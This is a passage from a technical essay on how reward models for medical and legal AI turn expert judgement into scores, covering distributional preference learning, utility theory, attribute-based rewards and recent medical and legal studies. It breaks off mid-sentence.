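These failures depend on what the raters know. If the doctors saw only the message about the headache and weighed the risks correctly, they would all choose the examination over reassurance, and the labels would be right. The labels can go wrong when raters know more than the model, or when each rater pictures a different patient. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking matches average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That condition doesn't hold here, because the benefit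 of reassurance varies enormously with the hidden context and the benefit of the examination doesn't vary at all.

No amount of comparison data can guarantee the correct averages in general. Numerical ratings could, because ordinary regression on ratings converges on the average benefit, but only if the scale had enough range. If the strongest grade counted only twice as much as the weakest, reassurance would average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1 and again rank above the examination. A few people with extreme opinions can also dominate an average. This is less worrying when an extreme rating reflects a serious harm, such as a brain haemorrhage, than when it reflects a matter of taste, such as a strong dislike of bullet points.

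### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In the simpler version, the reward model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts choices with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels, so it can represent an answer that is usually good and occasionally terrible.

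The training data are still ordinary comparisons. A 70% win rate between two answers fits either a small lead with little variation or a large lead with a lot, so estimating the spread requires comparisons with other answers. Suppose another answer is plainly bad, with a reward of −5 in every case. A reliably decent answer would beat it almost every time, but reassurance would still lose 30% of the time. Explaining this pattern requires a wide range of rewards for reassurance rather than a single number.

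They tested the method on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model that information. They measured the share of variation in reward that the text explained. With the mean-and-deviation version, that share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two together. The drop showed that the raters had been given different instructions.

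Developers can also use the range to make a model more cautious by rewarding an answer according to the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts. The version with fixed reward levels preferred it for 32.1% when it used the average and 13.4% when it used the lowest 1% of the range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% either way, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

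In the headache example, the low end of the range would favour the examination over reassurance. But a wide range only shows that something is missing. The cause could be an unseen medical record or raters with different tastes, and someone has to look at the cases to find out which. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the method estimates the range accurately.

### Three doctors' accounts of the work

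The feature 第一财经 carried in August 2026 contains interviews with three pseudonymous doctors who had labelled or graded medical AI, including the neurosurgery graduate who rated a health assistant. The doctors describe their working conditions but give no measurements of how those conditions affected a model.

One labeller spent three years tagging diagnoses, drugs and operations in hospital records for a system that suggested treatments. The labeller thought the system had barely improved in that time and never suggested anything beyond the guidelines. The daily target began at 150 patients and kept rising, until even 300 did not earn full performance pay. A new patient took two or three minutes, so 300 would take at least ten hours, and a patient with a long history could take more than twenty minutes. A similar quota for comparisons would leave raters little time to look for hidden differences,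 though these tags were not preference labels.

The neurosurgery graduate, by contrast, saw improvements within weeks and remembered one answer with particular admiration. A user had uploaded test results showing a raised level of CA125, a blood marker that can point to gynaecological or digestive tumours. The user had also had a prostate test, so the assistant ruled out gynaecological disease and warned only about digestive tumours. A reward model given the CA125 result without the prostate test would lack the information that explains why this answer was better.

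The third doctor, a dermatologist with more than 20 years' experience, had the opposite problem from the doctors in the headache example, because the rater lacked context too. The job was to diagnose skin conditions from a single photograph with no other information. Some doctors wrote detailed diagnoses and others wrote a few words, and they used different names for the same disease. Reconciling the answers was unpaid, so two or three hours of work often earned one hour's wages. The dermatologist left after two weeks.

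A few months later the company invited the dermatologist back. The project had new managers, and there was a training session to make the doctors' approaches more uniform. The trainers told the doctors not to diagnose very rare diseases. The dermatologist thought that a photograph without a patient history called for a longer list of possibilities, including rare ones, and suspected that the company wanted to avoid time-consuming disagreements. If doctors followed the instruction, their labels would agree more often, but a model trained on those labels could not learn when an experienced dermatologist would suspect a rare disease.

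## Whether one number can represent a many-sided judgement

More careful labelling would not be enough if no single number could represent what experts think. Economists have studied this problem since the 1940s. Their results help to separate three claims that critics of scalar rewards often run together:

- Expert judgement has many dimensions.
- No single number can put the answers in the expert's order.
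- No weighted sum of scores can put the answers in the expert's order.

A weighted sum can reproduce an expert's ranking of answers even when the expert considers many attributes. In the constructed case, the expert chose answer A, but a plain average put answer B ahead. If urgency counts three times as much as each of the other attributes, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.57, which matches the expert's choice.

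Sometimes no weighted sum of scores matches an expert's ranking, but another way of combining them into one number does. Suppose an expert compares three ways of giving a patient bad news. One scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for kindness, another scores 0 and 1, and a balanced answer scores 0.45 on both. The expert prefers the balanced answer. With weights of w and 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never comes first. But if each answer receives the lower of its two scores, the results are 0, 0 and 0.45, and the balanced answer comes first. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this weakness of weighted sums to argue against scalar rewards, but the argument does not apply to single numbers calculated in other ways.

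### When a ranking has a number

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a person's preferences as answers to a questionnaire about every pair of options. For each pair, x and y, the person can prefer x, prefer y or find them equally desirable. The preferences are complete if the person can answer every question. They are transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z.

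Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of answers can be represented by giving each answer a number, however many attributes the expert considered. The worst answer gets a 1, the next worst a 2, and so on, with tied answers sharing a number. These numbers record only the order, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* explains, so any others in the same order would work equally well, such as 1, 10 and 1,000 in place of 1, 2 and 3.

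Infinite sets can need a further condition, continuity. Continuity requires that if a series of options gets closer and closer to x, and every option in the series is at least as good as y, then x is also at least as good as y. Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of options described by quantities, such as scores, has a numerical representation.

A strict priority rule, which economists call a lexicographic ordering, compares options on the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties. Osborne and Rubinstein's example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. One customer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. With rows numbered from the screen and columns from the left, this formula ranks all 2,000 seats correctly:

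number = 50 × row − column + 1

The formula is a weighted sum, and it works because moving back one row is worth more than any move within a row.

No such weight exists if the most important attribute is continuous. Suppose urgency can take any value from 0 to 1, and the expert uses politeness, which is either present or absent, only to break ties. At each level of urgency, the polite answer needs a higher number than the impolite one, which leaves a gap between them. Gaps for different levels can't overlap, because every answer at the higher level must get a higher number than every answer at the lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level of urgency would need a different fraction. But all the fractions can be put in a list, and no list can include every value from 0 to 1, so there are too few fractions and the numbers cannot exist. Columbia University's *Utility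 Maximization 2* gives an ordering of this kind as an example of a complete ranking without a utility function, the economists' name for a number that represents preferences.

The rule breaks the continuity condition. An impolite answer with an urgency above 0.5 beats a polite answer at exactly 0.5, however small the lead, but loses when the two are equally urgent. In *Decision Processes*, a review of the book that contained Debreu's theorem, Suppes (1955) mentions lexicographic orderings as the exception.

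Real scores come in discrete steps, so a single number can rank every combination of them by strict priority, known as a lexicographic ordering. For example, four attributes scored from 0 to 1 to two decimal places allow 101⁴, or about 104 million, combinations, which a nine-digit number could rank. Vamplew and colleagues write that a scalar cannot represent a lexicographic ordering, but this is true only when the attributes are continuous, not when a rubric has a finite number of grades.

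Designers often choose much smaller weights. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of AI search agents, scores each final answer from 0 to 1 and adds a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding relevant material. A better final answer is guaranteed to rank higher only when its score leads by more than 0.25. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 with a bonus of 0.2 outranks one that scores 0.6 with no bonus.

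### When outcomes are uncertain

Training usually maximises average reward, because a policy's output is partly random and the same advice can turn out well or badly. The average depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. If three outcomes score 1, 2 and 3, an even chance of the best or worst averages 2, the same as the middle outcome. If they score 1, 10 and 1,000, their order is unchanged, but the same gamble averages 500.5, far above the middle outcome.

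In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices between gambles match the average of some utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four conditions, or axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles. In the other two, pX + (1 − p)Z means a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

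- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then some p makes pX + (1 − p)Z exactly as good as Y.

A person who meets all four conditions has a utility whose average ranks every gamble in the person's order of preference. The only changes to the utility that preserve this ranking are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. These are also the changes to a group's rewards that leave GRPO's advantages the same.

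Strict priorities violate continuity even when there are only three outcomes. Let X be a courteous answer that sends the man with the tight jaw to hospital, Y a curt answer that does the same, and Z an answer that misses the emergency. If avoiding a missed emergency has strict priority, a gamble between X and Z is worse than Y whenever it carries any chance of Z. With no chance of Z, the gamble is just X, which is better than Y, so no gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Large weights don't solve this, because with utilities of 1,001, 1,000 and 0 for X, Y and Z, maximising the average would still mean accepting any risk of a missed emergency below 1 in 1,001 for the sake of courtesy.

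Experts probably don't hold strict priorities of this kind. A doctor who did would send everyone with a headache to hospital, because even a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of a missed emergency would outweigh any amount of cost and worry. Anyone who does want a strict priority can drop the continuity axiom. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a list of numbers then replaces the single utility. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation of such lists, in which the average of the first number decides between options and the averages of later numbers break ties.

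### Building a utility from several attributes

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) explains how to construct a utility from separate attributes. The simplest version is additive:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Each uᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of an attribute to 1 for the best, and the weights kᵢ add up to 1. To find an attribute's weight, the analyst asks the expert to imagine an answer that is best on that attribute and worst on all the others. The expert compares it with a gamble between a perfect answer and one that is worst on everything. The weight is the probability of the perfect answer at which the expert has no preference between the gamble and the imagined answer.

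The additive form requires additive independence, which means the expert cares only about the chances of each level on each attribute, and not about which levels occur together. This condition fails for the man with the tight jaw, because diet advice is worth little to him if nobody calls the ambulance. Suppose an answer with both pieces of advice is worth 1, one with only the ambulance advice 0.9, one with only the diet advice 0.01, and one with neither 0. An even chance of both or neither averages 0.5, while an even chance of only the ambulance advice or only the diet advice averages 0.455. An additive utility would have to rate these gambles equally, because both offer a 50% chance of each piece of advice.

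Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative form allows for this kind of interaction:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)…(1 + Kkₙuₙ)

The weights no longer have to add up to 1, and the analyst chooses K so that a perfect answer has a utility of 1. A positive K means that the attributes are worth more together than separately, and a negative K means that one can partly substitute for another. The form requires only utility independence, meaning that the expert's choices between gambles on some attributes do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. In this example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.01, and K is 10. With the urgency and completeness scores from the constructed case as the two attributes, answer A has a utility of 0.93 and answer B has a utility of 0.21.

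If the developer needs only a ranking, a sum can work under a weaker condition, preferential independence. This means that when options differ only in certain attributes, the expert ranks them the same way whatever the levels of the others. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013; first published in 1960) shows that an additive formula can represent a complete, transitive and continuous ranking if at least three attributes matter and every group of them meets this condition. The multiplicative form also satisfies preferential independence, because taking logarithms turns its product into a sum.

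A third attribute, clear wording, makes even this weaker condition fail. If an answer opens by telling the man to call an ambulance, the expert would rather add diet advice than improve the wording. If the warning comes only in the last line, the expert would rather improve the wording, because the man might then notice it. The following utilities fit these preferences:

| | Diet advice, unclear wording | No diet advice, clear wording |
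|---|---|---|
| Opens with the ambulance | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Mentions danger only at the end | 0.01 | 0.05 |

No additive formula can reproduce this ranking. Diet advice would have to add more points than clear wording in the top row and fewer in the bottom row, but in an additive formula the points for each feature are the same in every row. A single number per answer can still represent the ranking, because the table already assigns one to each.

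### Values that experts cannot rank

So far the expert has been able to compare every pair of answers. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some valuable options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. His test is to improve one of them slightly. If they had been equally good, the improved option would now be better than the other, so if it is not better, they were not equal.

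Medical advice may include such cases. One answer might give a patient with advanced cancer the survival figures, while another might start with a question about how much the patient wants to know. An expert might rank neither above the other, and might still not do so if the first answer had a slightly clearer table of figures. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that some options like these are still comparable because they are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Ordinary numbers can't represent either view, since one number must be higher than, lower than or equal to another.

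Osborne and Rubinstein show how ranking options by several considerations can leave some pairs unranked. Under a unanimity rule, one option ranks above another only if no consideration counts against it. Neither answer in the constructed case would rank above the other, because A is better on urgency and B on completeness.

A number can still be useful when the expert's ranking is incomplete. If the rankings the expert gives for a finite set of answers are consistent, it is always possible to fill in the missing ones without contradicting them. Suppose the expert ranks the clearer table of figures above the original but can't compare either with the answer that asks first. Scores of 2 for the clearer table, 1 for the original and 3 for the answer that asks first match the one ranking the expert gave. But they also put the answer that asks first at the top, and nobody could tell from the scores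 that the expert never made that judgement.

Economists have also represented incomplete preferences with several utilities, so that one option ranks above another only when every utility ranks it higher. Nishimura and Ok (2018) develop a theory of this kind for preferences that may be both incomplete and intransitive. A developer could likewise keep several scoring formulas and ask an expert to review the answers that the formulas rank differently.

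### Preferences that go round in a circle

Some preferences are complete but not transitive. Suppose an expert prefers whichever answer wins on at least two of three criteria:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | P | Q | R |
| Accuracy | Q | R | P |
| Clarity | R | P | Q |

Experts might judge that answer P beats answer Q on safety and clarity, Q beats answer R on safety and accuracy, and R beats P on accuracy and clarity. If they prefer whichever answer wins on more criteria, they will choose P over Q, Q over R and R over P, and no single reward score can represent that cycle. If experts made these choices two-thirds of the time for each pair, a Bradley–Terry reward model would give all three answers the same reward and predict an even split for every pair.

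People often give intransitive answers. Osborne and Rubinstein report a questionnaire in which about 1,300 people compared nine holiday packages, two at a time. Only 15% never violated transitivity, and the median was 6 violations among the 84 sets of three packages. A quarter of the participants were inconsistent about one set that contained the same Paris weekend twice, with its features listed in a different order.

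Cycles like this one look like mistakes, and Osborne and Rubinstein observe that people tend to be embarrassed by them and revise their answers. A reward may be better if it doesn't reproduce these mistakes. But consistent answers don't prove careful judgement, because many of the consistent participants could have been following a simple rule, such as looking only at the price. A doctor who always prefers the shorter answer would also produce transitive labels. Cycles can also appear when developers pool the labels of experts who disagree.

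### Goals that depend on what came before

Reinforcement learning often uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no such reward can express some tasks. One such task is for an agent on a grid to choose any direction and keep moving that way. If the situation includes only the agent's position, no Markov reward scores all four ways of doing this above every other behaviour.

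A medical version of another of their examples is easy to check. Suppose an assistant sends two messages and should ask about the patient's medicines in exactly one of them. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for asking in each message, and n₁ and n₂ the rewards for not asking. Both good plans must earn the highest possible total, T:

a₁ + n₂ = T and n₁ + a₂ = T

Adding these gives (a₁ + a₂) + (n₁ + n₂) = 2T, so the average of the total rewards for asking twice and for never asking is T. Neither total can exceed T, so both equal T, and the good and bad plans earn the same reward.

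Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen tasks in small simulated environments. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that their proofs give counterexamples but don't specify exactly which tasks have a reward.

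The problem disappears if the reward can depend on the whole history. Reward models for language models usually take the conversation and the complete answer as input, so they could give a high score for asking once and a low score for asking twice. A developer who scored each message without the earlier ones would face the problem again.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the average total of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different hypothesis, that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social skill to protect them. Silver and colleagues suggest that many rewards could produce these abilities, so their hypothesis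 does not require a reward that captures everything an expert values. However, they write that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and treat learning with several objectives as a special case.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They argue that animals have several drives that no single signal could combine, partly because an animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours. They also doubt that designers could write a safe scalar reward even if one existed in theory. A self-driving car, for example, has to balance travel time, energy use and harm to different people, but its engineers are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers.

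Bowling and colleagues ask exactly what has to be true for the reward hypothesis to hold. If preferences over histories meet the four axioms, a suitable reward always exists, provided that it can depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the increase in utility that the step brings:

reward for a step = utility of the history with the step − utility of the history without it

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. The preference can therefore weaken or vanish, but it can't reverse. The example of the assistant that should ask about medicines exactly once breaks this axiom, because asking in the second message is better than not asking if the assistant didn't ask in the first, but worse if it did.

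Some ordinary-looking goals break the earlier axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the average of another within a limit can violate independence. Suppose a health service wants the most helpful assistant that misses no more than 1% of emergencies on average. Assistant X misses 0.5% and scores 5 for helpfulness, while Y misses 2% and scores 9. The service prefers X, because Y is over the limit. It then considers giving half its patients a third assistant, Z, which misses no emergencies and scores 5, and giving the other half either X or Y. Using X with Z gives an average helpfulness of 5 and a miss rate of 0.25%. Using Y with Z gives 7 and exactly 1%, which is within the limit, so the service now prefers Y to X for the other half.

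The main disagreement is whether this is a fault in the goal or in the axiom. Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as conditions that rational goals meet, and they note that lists of rewards can express more than a scalar reward only by violating at least one axiom. But health services do limit average error rates, and it is not obvious that doing so is irrational. The theorem does not settle the question, and Bowling and colleagues present it as neither a simple confirmation nor a refutation of the reward hypothesis.

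### Changing priorities later

A number that ranks every answer correctly may still be useless once the experts' priorities change. Suppose a third answer, C, in the constructed case scored 0.9 for urgency, 0.9 for accuracy, 0.6 for completeness and 0.6 for communication. B and C would both average 0.75. Suppose also that the developer stored only these plain averages. If the experts later decided that urgency should count three times as much, C would rise to 0.80 and B would fall to 0.57. The developer could calculate this from the four separate scores but not from the averages.

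Vamplew and colleagues consider this flexibility a major advantage of separate rewards. An agent can learn policies for many possible trade-offs, and people can then choose one, review the results and choose again. The agent can also explain a decision by describing the trade-off it made and what a different one would have led to, while an agent with a single reward can report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward. Storing separate scores does not guarantee these benefits. A policy trained on one weighting would usually need more training after the weights changed. The scores also show that B lost points for urgency, but not what the expert noticed about the man's symptoms that made the delay dangerous.

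## Scoring separate attributes

In attribute scoring, a rater or a model gives every answer separate scores on the same few dimensions, such as urgency, accuracy and completeness. A criterion is narrower. "Tells the user to call an ambulance in the first sentence" suits an answer to the man with the tight jaw but not an answer to someone asking about vitamins, whereas a doctor could score both answers for urgency.

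Because attributes are general, urgency scores from thousands of unrelated questions can train one reward model, which can then be used on questions no expert has seen. But general attributes are also vague. A rater scoring completeness has to work out what a complete answer to each question would contain, and two raters may disagree.

### From ratings to a reward

The simplest design is a separate reward model for each attribute. Experts compare pairs of answers on urgency alone, and the developer trains a Bradley–Terry model on those labels, then repeats the process for completeness and the other attributes. In the constructed case, experts would prefer A over B for urgency and B over A for completeness. These labels would contradict each other in a single pool, but each is useful for training its own model. The developer can replace one model without changing the others, but has to run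 all of them on every answer.

A single model with several outputs is cheaper to run. The language model turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, h, and each attribute has its own small final layer:

score for attribute i = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

The dot means the layer multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds the results. Training usually minimises the squared difference between each output and the expert's rating. If the expert rates answer A 1.0 for urgency and the model predicts 0.6, the penalty is 0.16. Since all the attributes share h, training on one can improve or worsen the model's scores for the others.

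Both designs produce a list of scores, so the developer still needs a rule for combining them. A model can learn that rule too. A small extra network reads the question and gives each attribute a weight g, with the weights adding up to 1:

reward = g₁(question) × score₁ + g₂(question) × score₂ + …

The network learns these weights from experts' overall preferences. Suppose it gives urgency a weight of 0.7 for the man with the tight jaw and gives each of the other three attributes 0.1. Answer A then gets an overall score of 0.87 and answer B gets 0.42. For a less alarming question, the weights might be 0.1 for urgency, 0.4 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for communication. Two answers with the same attribute scores as A and B would then get overall scores of 0.65 and 0.86.

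This solves only part of the problem. The weights depend on the question, not the answer, and GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the reward within each group is still a weighted sum with fixed weights. It can't represent the judgement of an expert who values diet advice more when the answer has already told the man to call an ambulance.

In 2023 Zeqiu Wu and colleagues asked people to mark irrelevant, false and missing material in long answers, and trained a separate reward model for each type of error. NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, from the same year, contains ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which suit a model that gives several scores. ArmoRM, released in 2024, scores 19 attributes and weights them according to the question. Many developers have since moved to single-score models trained on far larger sets of comparisons, or to written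 criteria and models that reason before they score.

### Six dimensions of usefulness

*Quark Medical Alignment*, from Alibaba, collected some of the most detailed attribute labels in medicine. It divided the usefulness of an answer into relevance, logical coherence, completeness, harmlessness, presentation and helpfulness, which here means being concise and giving conclusions the user can act on. Raters inspected the whole answer, then its paragraphs and sentences, and chose from dozens of labels for particular faults. For example, contradictions between main arguments and contradictions between minor points had separate labels. When raters compared two answers, they also graded the difference as slight, moderate or significant.

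The separate labels revealed a conflict that overall preferences would have hidden. Raters judging correctness tended to favour shorter answers, while raters judging completeness favoured longer ones. When the team mixed the two sets of labels without correcting for length, the reward model tended to learn that longer answers were better, so the team balanced the lengths of the answers in the training data.

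Standard Bradley–Terry training discards tied pairs, but the team kept some of them and trained the model to give tied answers similar rewards. Adding 500 ties to 3,500 comparisons of multi-turn conversations raised the reward model's accuracy on such conversations from 76.7% to 79.6%, but adding 1,000 lowered it to 74.6%. The printed penalty for ties, −log σ(|r(A) − r(B)|), is probably a mistake, because it falls from 0.69 for equal rewards to 0.31 for a gap of 1, when it should rise as the rewards move apart.

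The finished reward model scored 0.74 on questions about the causes of disease, but was weaker on treatment plans (0.62) and precautions (0.57). Bad advice in these two areas could do the most direct harm.

The team combines the separate scores into one number just before GRPO. The rewards for usefulness, factual correctness, written criteria, user feedback and formatting are on different scales, so the team first standardises each one using the mean and standard deviation it had before reinforcement learning began. It then adds them up with weights that change during training. An attribute gains weight when its average score is far below a target, or when the model seems likely to be doing badly on it.

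An earlier version adjusted the weights to make every attribute contribute equally, and training became unstable. The policy learned formatting quickly, so the method gave formatting less weight and harder skills more. The policy's formatting then got worse, the method raised the formatting weight again, and the cycle repeated.

Senior physicians compared the two versions' answers to 100 difficult cases without knowing which version wrote which. They preferred the version trained with adaptive weights in 32 cases and the one trained with equal contributions in 15, and called the other 53 a draw. They found 9 severe errors with adaptive weights and 21 with equal contributions. The comparison shows that the choice of weights matters. Because both versions learned from separate attributes, it doesn't show whether either is better than a version trained on a single overall score.

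### Attribute scores without expert raters

Other medical projects keep the separate attributes but take experts out of the labelling. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts only defined and checked the standards. A language model then wrote questions for many combinations of attribute, clinical situation and medical discipline, with detailed requirements for each question. One question is whether a three-year-old taking acetaminophen can also have a compound cold medicine. A good answer must warn that the cold medicine may also contain acetaminophen, and that the combined dose could damage the liver.

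Each question was then paired with good, medium and poor answers, which a strong language model graded from 1 to 5 on every requirement. The grades were added up within each attribute to give the labels for the reward model. The reward model learns only the general attributes, not the requirements specific to each question.

The model turns the answer into one list of numbers and a written description of the attribute into another. The score is

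score = (answer · description) / length of the description

In geometric terms, this measures how far the answer extends in the direction of the description. Three Bradley–Terry penalties teach the model to rank good above medium, medium above poor, and good above poor. A further penalty is meant to keep the medium answer between the other two and prevent extreme gaps. If L(g) = −log σ(g) is the usual penalty for a gap of g, the additional one is

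[L(good − poor) − L(good − medium) − L(medium − poor)]²

If the medium answer is 3 points from each of the other two, the penalty is 0.009. If it is 5 points from one and 1 from the other, the penalty is 0.10, so the formula does favour a medium answer near the middle. But if both gaps are only 1 point, the penalty is 0.25, so the formula encourages large gaps instead of limiting them.

Jin and colleagues add the attribute scores together during reinforcement learning and give GRPO the total. Their model scored 62.7 out of 100 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, which is 45% higher than the score of the Qwen model they started from. On the same benchmark, it scored 74.3 for emergency referrals and 52.4 for awareness of context. They also report cutting expert labour by more than 90%. The contribution of the attribute scores is unclear,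 because the improvement also reflects an earlier stage of training on the best answers and they give no figures for a version without the geometric penalty.

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, went further and used neither raters nor a judge for the reward. Their method, Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), trains a small model on multiple-choice medical exams. It aims to improve accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness with rewards that a program can calculate:

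reward = 10 × accuracy + reasoning + 0.5 × consistency

The accuracy score is 1 for the right choice and 0 for a wrong one. The reasoning score is 1 if the response sets out intuitive and analytical reasoning in the required sections, and 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to them. The consistency score is the share of the text that is on task, which discourages the model from drifting into other languages. Any correct response outscores any wrong one, because a correct response earns at least 10 and a wrong one at most 2.

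The scores become a single number before GRPO calculates the advantages. GRPO then divides by the spread within the group, so a minor flaw can lower a response's advantage as much as a wrong answer does. Suppose five responses to a question are identical except that one chose the wrong answer. That response's advantage is −1.79. If all five are correct and one lacks only the cross-reference, its advantage is also −1.79. The large weight on accuracy therefore has no influence in groups where every response is correct.

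CRPO improved exam results compared with ordinary GRPO. After the same initial training on another model's reasoning, the model trained with CRPO scored 58.1% on the MedMCQA exam questions, and the one trained with GRPO scored 48.9%. On MedQA, the scores were 53.1% and 51.1%. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker, because the program can check that a conclusion refers to the reasoning, but not that the reasoning is medically sound or that it led the model to its answer.

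Gu and colleagues used language models to count good and bad features in the finished responses. On MedQA, the CRPO model made 12.95 accurate and relevant medical claims per response, against 11.09 with GRPO. On the harder MedXpertQA, it made fewer, 10.66 against 12.07. CRPO responses were longer than GRPO's, which makes higher counts easier to reach. Unsupported claims were slightly less common with CRPO than with GRPO on all three exams, but more common than in the original model. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to check these results.

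### Do automatic scores match doctors' judgements?

If a language model supplies the attribute scores, they need to reflect what a doctor would notice on each attribute. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,026 questions about medical images. Three general practitioners with four to five years' experience compared two AI answers to each question and chose the better one for accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. Ding and colleagues then asked 32 models to make the same comparisons.

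The best model, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the doctors 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Models built specifically for medicine did worse than the leading general ones, agreeing 51% to 58% of the time. Most models agreed with the doctors on accuracy only about 55% of the time. Agreement on comprehensiveness was closer to 60%, but varied widely across models. A reward built from such scores would rate each attribute separately, but its accuracy score would be a poor guide to what a doctor thought of the answer's accuracy.

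These results probably understate what judges can do now. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Ding and colleagues deliberately kept questions that small models found difficult. Judging text alone may also be easier than judging answers about images.

The doctors' reliability is also uncertain. In a check of 84 uncertain cases, at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer, which is guaranteed when three people choose between two options. All three agreed for most attributes, which is better evidence, but the sample is small.

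### Style, content and reasoning in law

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares separate reward models with a general one more directly, in the field of law. The team worked with legal experts to divide the quality of Chinese legal answers into three dimensions. Style covers the wording and sentence structure. Element covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision. Chain covers the reasoning, including whether its steps are complete, correct and in a sensible order.

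The experts helped define the dimensions, but programs and a language model produced the scores. The style score measures how closely an answer resembles real court judgments in features such as legal vocabulary, sentence length and the frequency of conjunctions. This rewards conventional legal writing, which may not be the clearest for a client. For the legal elements, the language model gives each answer four scores from 0 to 1. These are averaged before the reward model is trained, and the answer with the higher average is preferred in each training pair.

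Cai and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry model for each dimension, all starting from the same language model. They then tried to merge the three by task arithmetic, which adds together the changes that each round of training made to the original model's weights:

merged weights = original + (style − original) + (element − original) + (chain − original)

The three sets of changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, which gave some reason to hope that they would not interfere with one another.

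The following table compares these models with Skywork, a general-purpose reward model that gives one score per answer. The style column shows the percentage of pairs in which the scorer chose the genuine legal text over an AI-written one. The other two columns show how well the answers each method chose as the best of five AI answers did on a separate legal test.

| Method | Style | Element | Chain |
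|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice or average candidate | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Original rules and judge | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Separate reward models | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Merged reward model | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |
| Skywork | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

The separate models did better than the rules and judge that had labelled their training data. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because the original scores often tied, while a reward model can make finer distinctions. Merging kept most of the benefit for legal elements but lost 12 points on style and most of the gain on reasoning.

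Skywork, which had no legal dimensions, came close to the specialised models on style and reasoning and beat them on legal elements. The specialised models achieved similar results with far less training data. But the comparison gives little support to the idea that a single score cannot be used to identify a good legal answer.

Cai and colleagues also trained a separate policy with each dimension's reward model. The average score for legal elements rose from 60.6 to 66.7, compared with 60.9 for a policy trained with a reward based only on the final answer. The reasoning score barely changed, from 56.0 to 56.4. They conclude that the benefit comes from giving the reward several dimensions. But each policy learned from only one dimension, and the comparison did not include a policy trained on Skywork's overall score. The results show that a learned reward can work better than one based only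 on the final answer, but not whether dividing the reward caused the improvement.

### Overlapping attributes and the halo effect

Attributes with different names may measure much the same thing. Suppose a developer adds "thoroughness" to the constructed case and raters give it the same scores as completeness. Completeness then counts twice in the plain average, though nobody decided that it should. The average for answer A falls from 0.675 to 0.60, and the average for answer B rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The risk of double counting grows with the number of scales, and *ResidencyRL* has 26.

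The Alibaba team reduces the weight of rewards that move together. Each reward's weight is multiplied by

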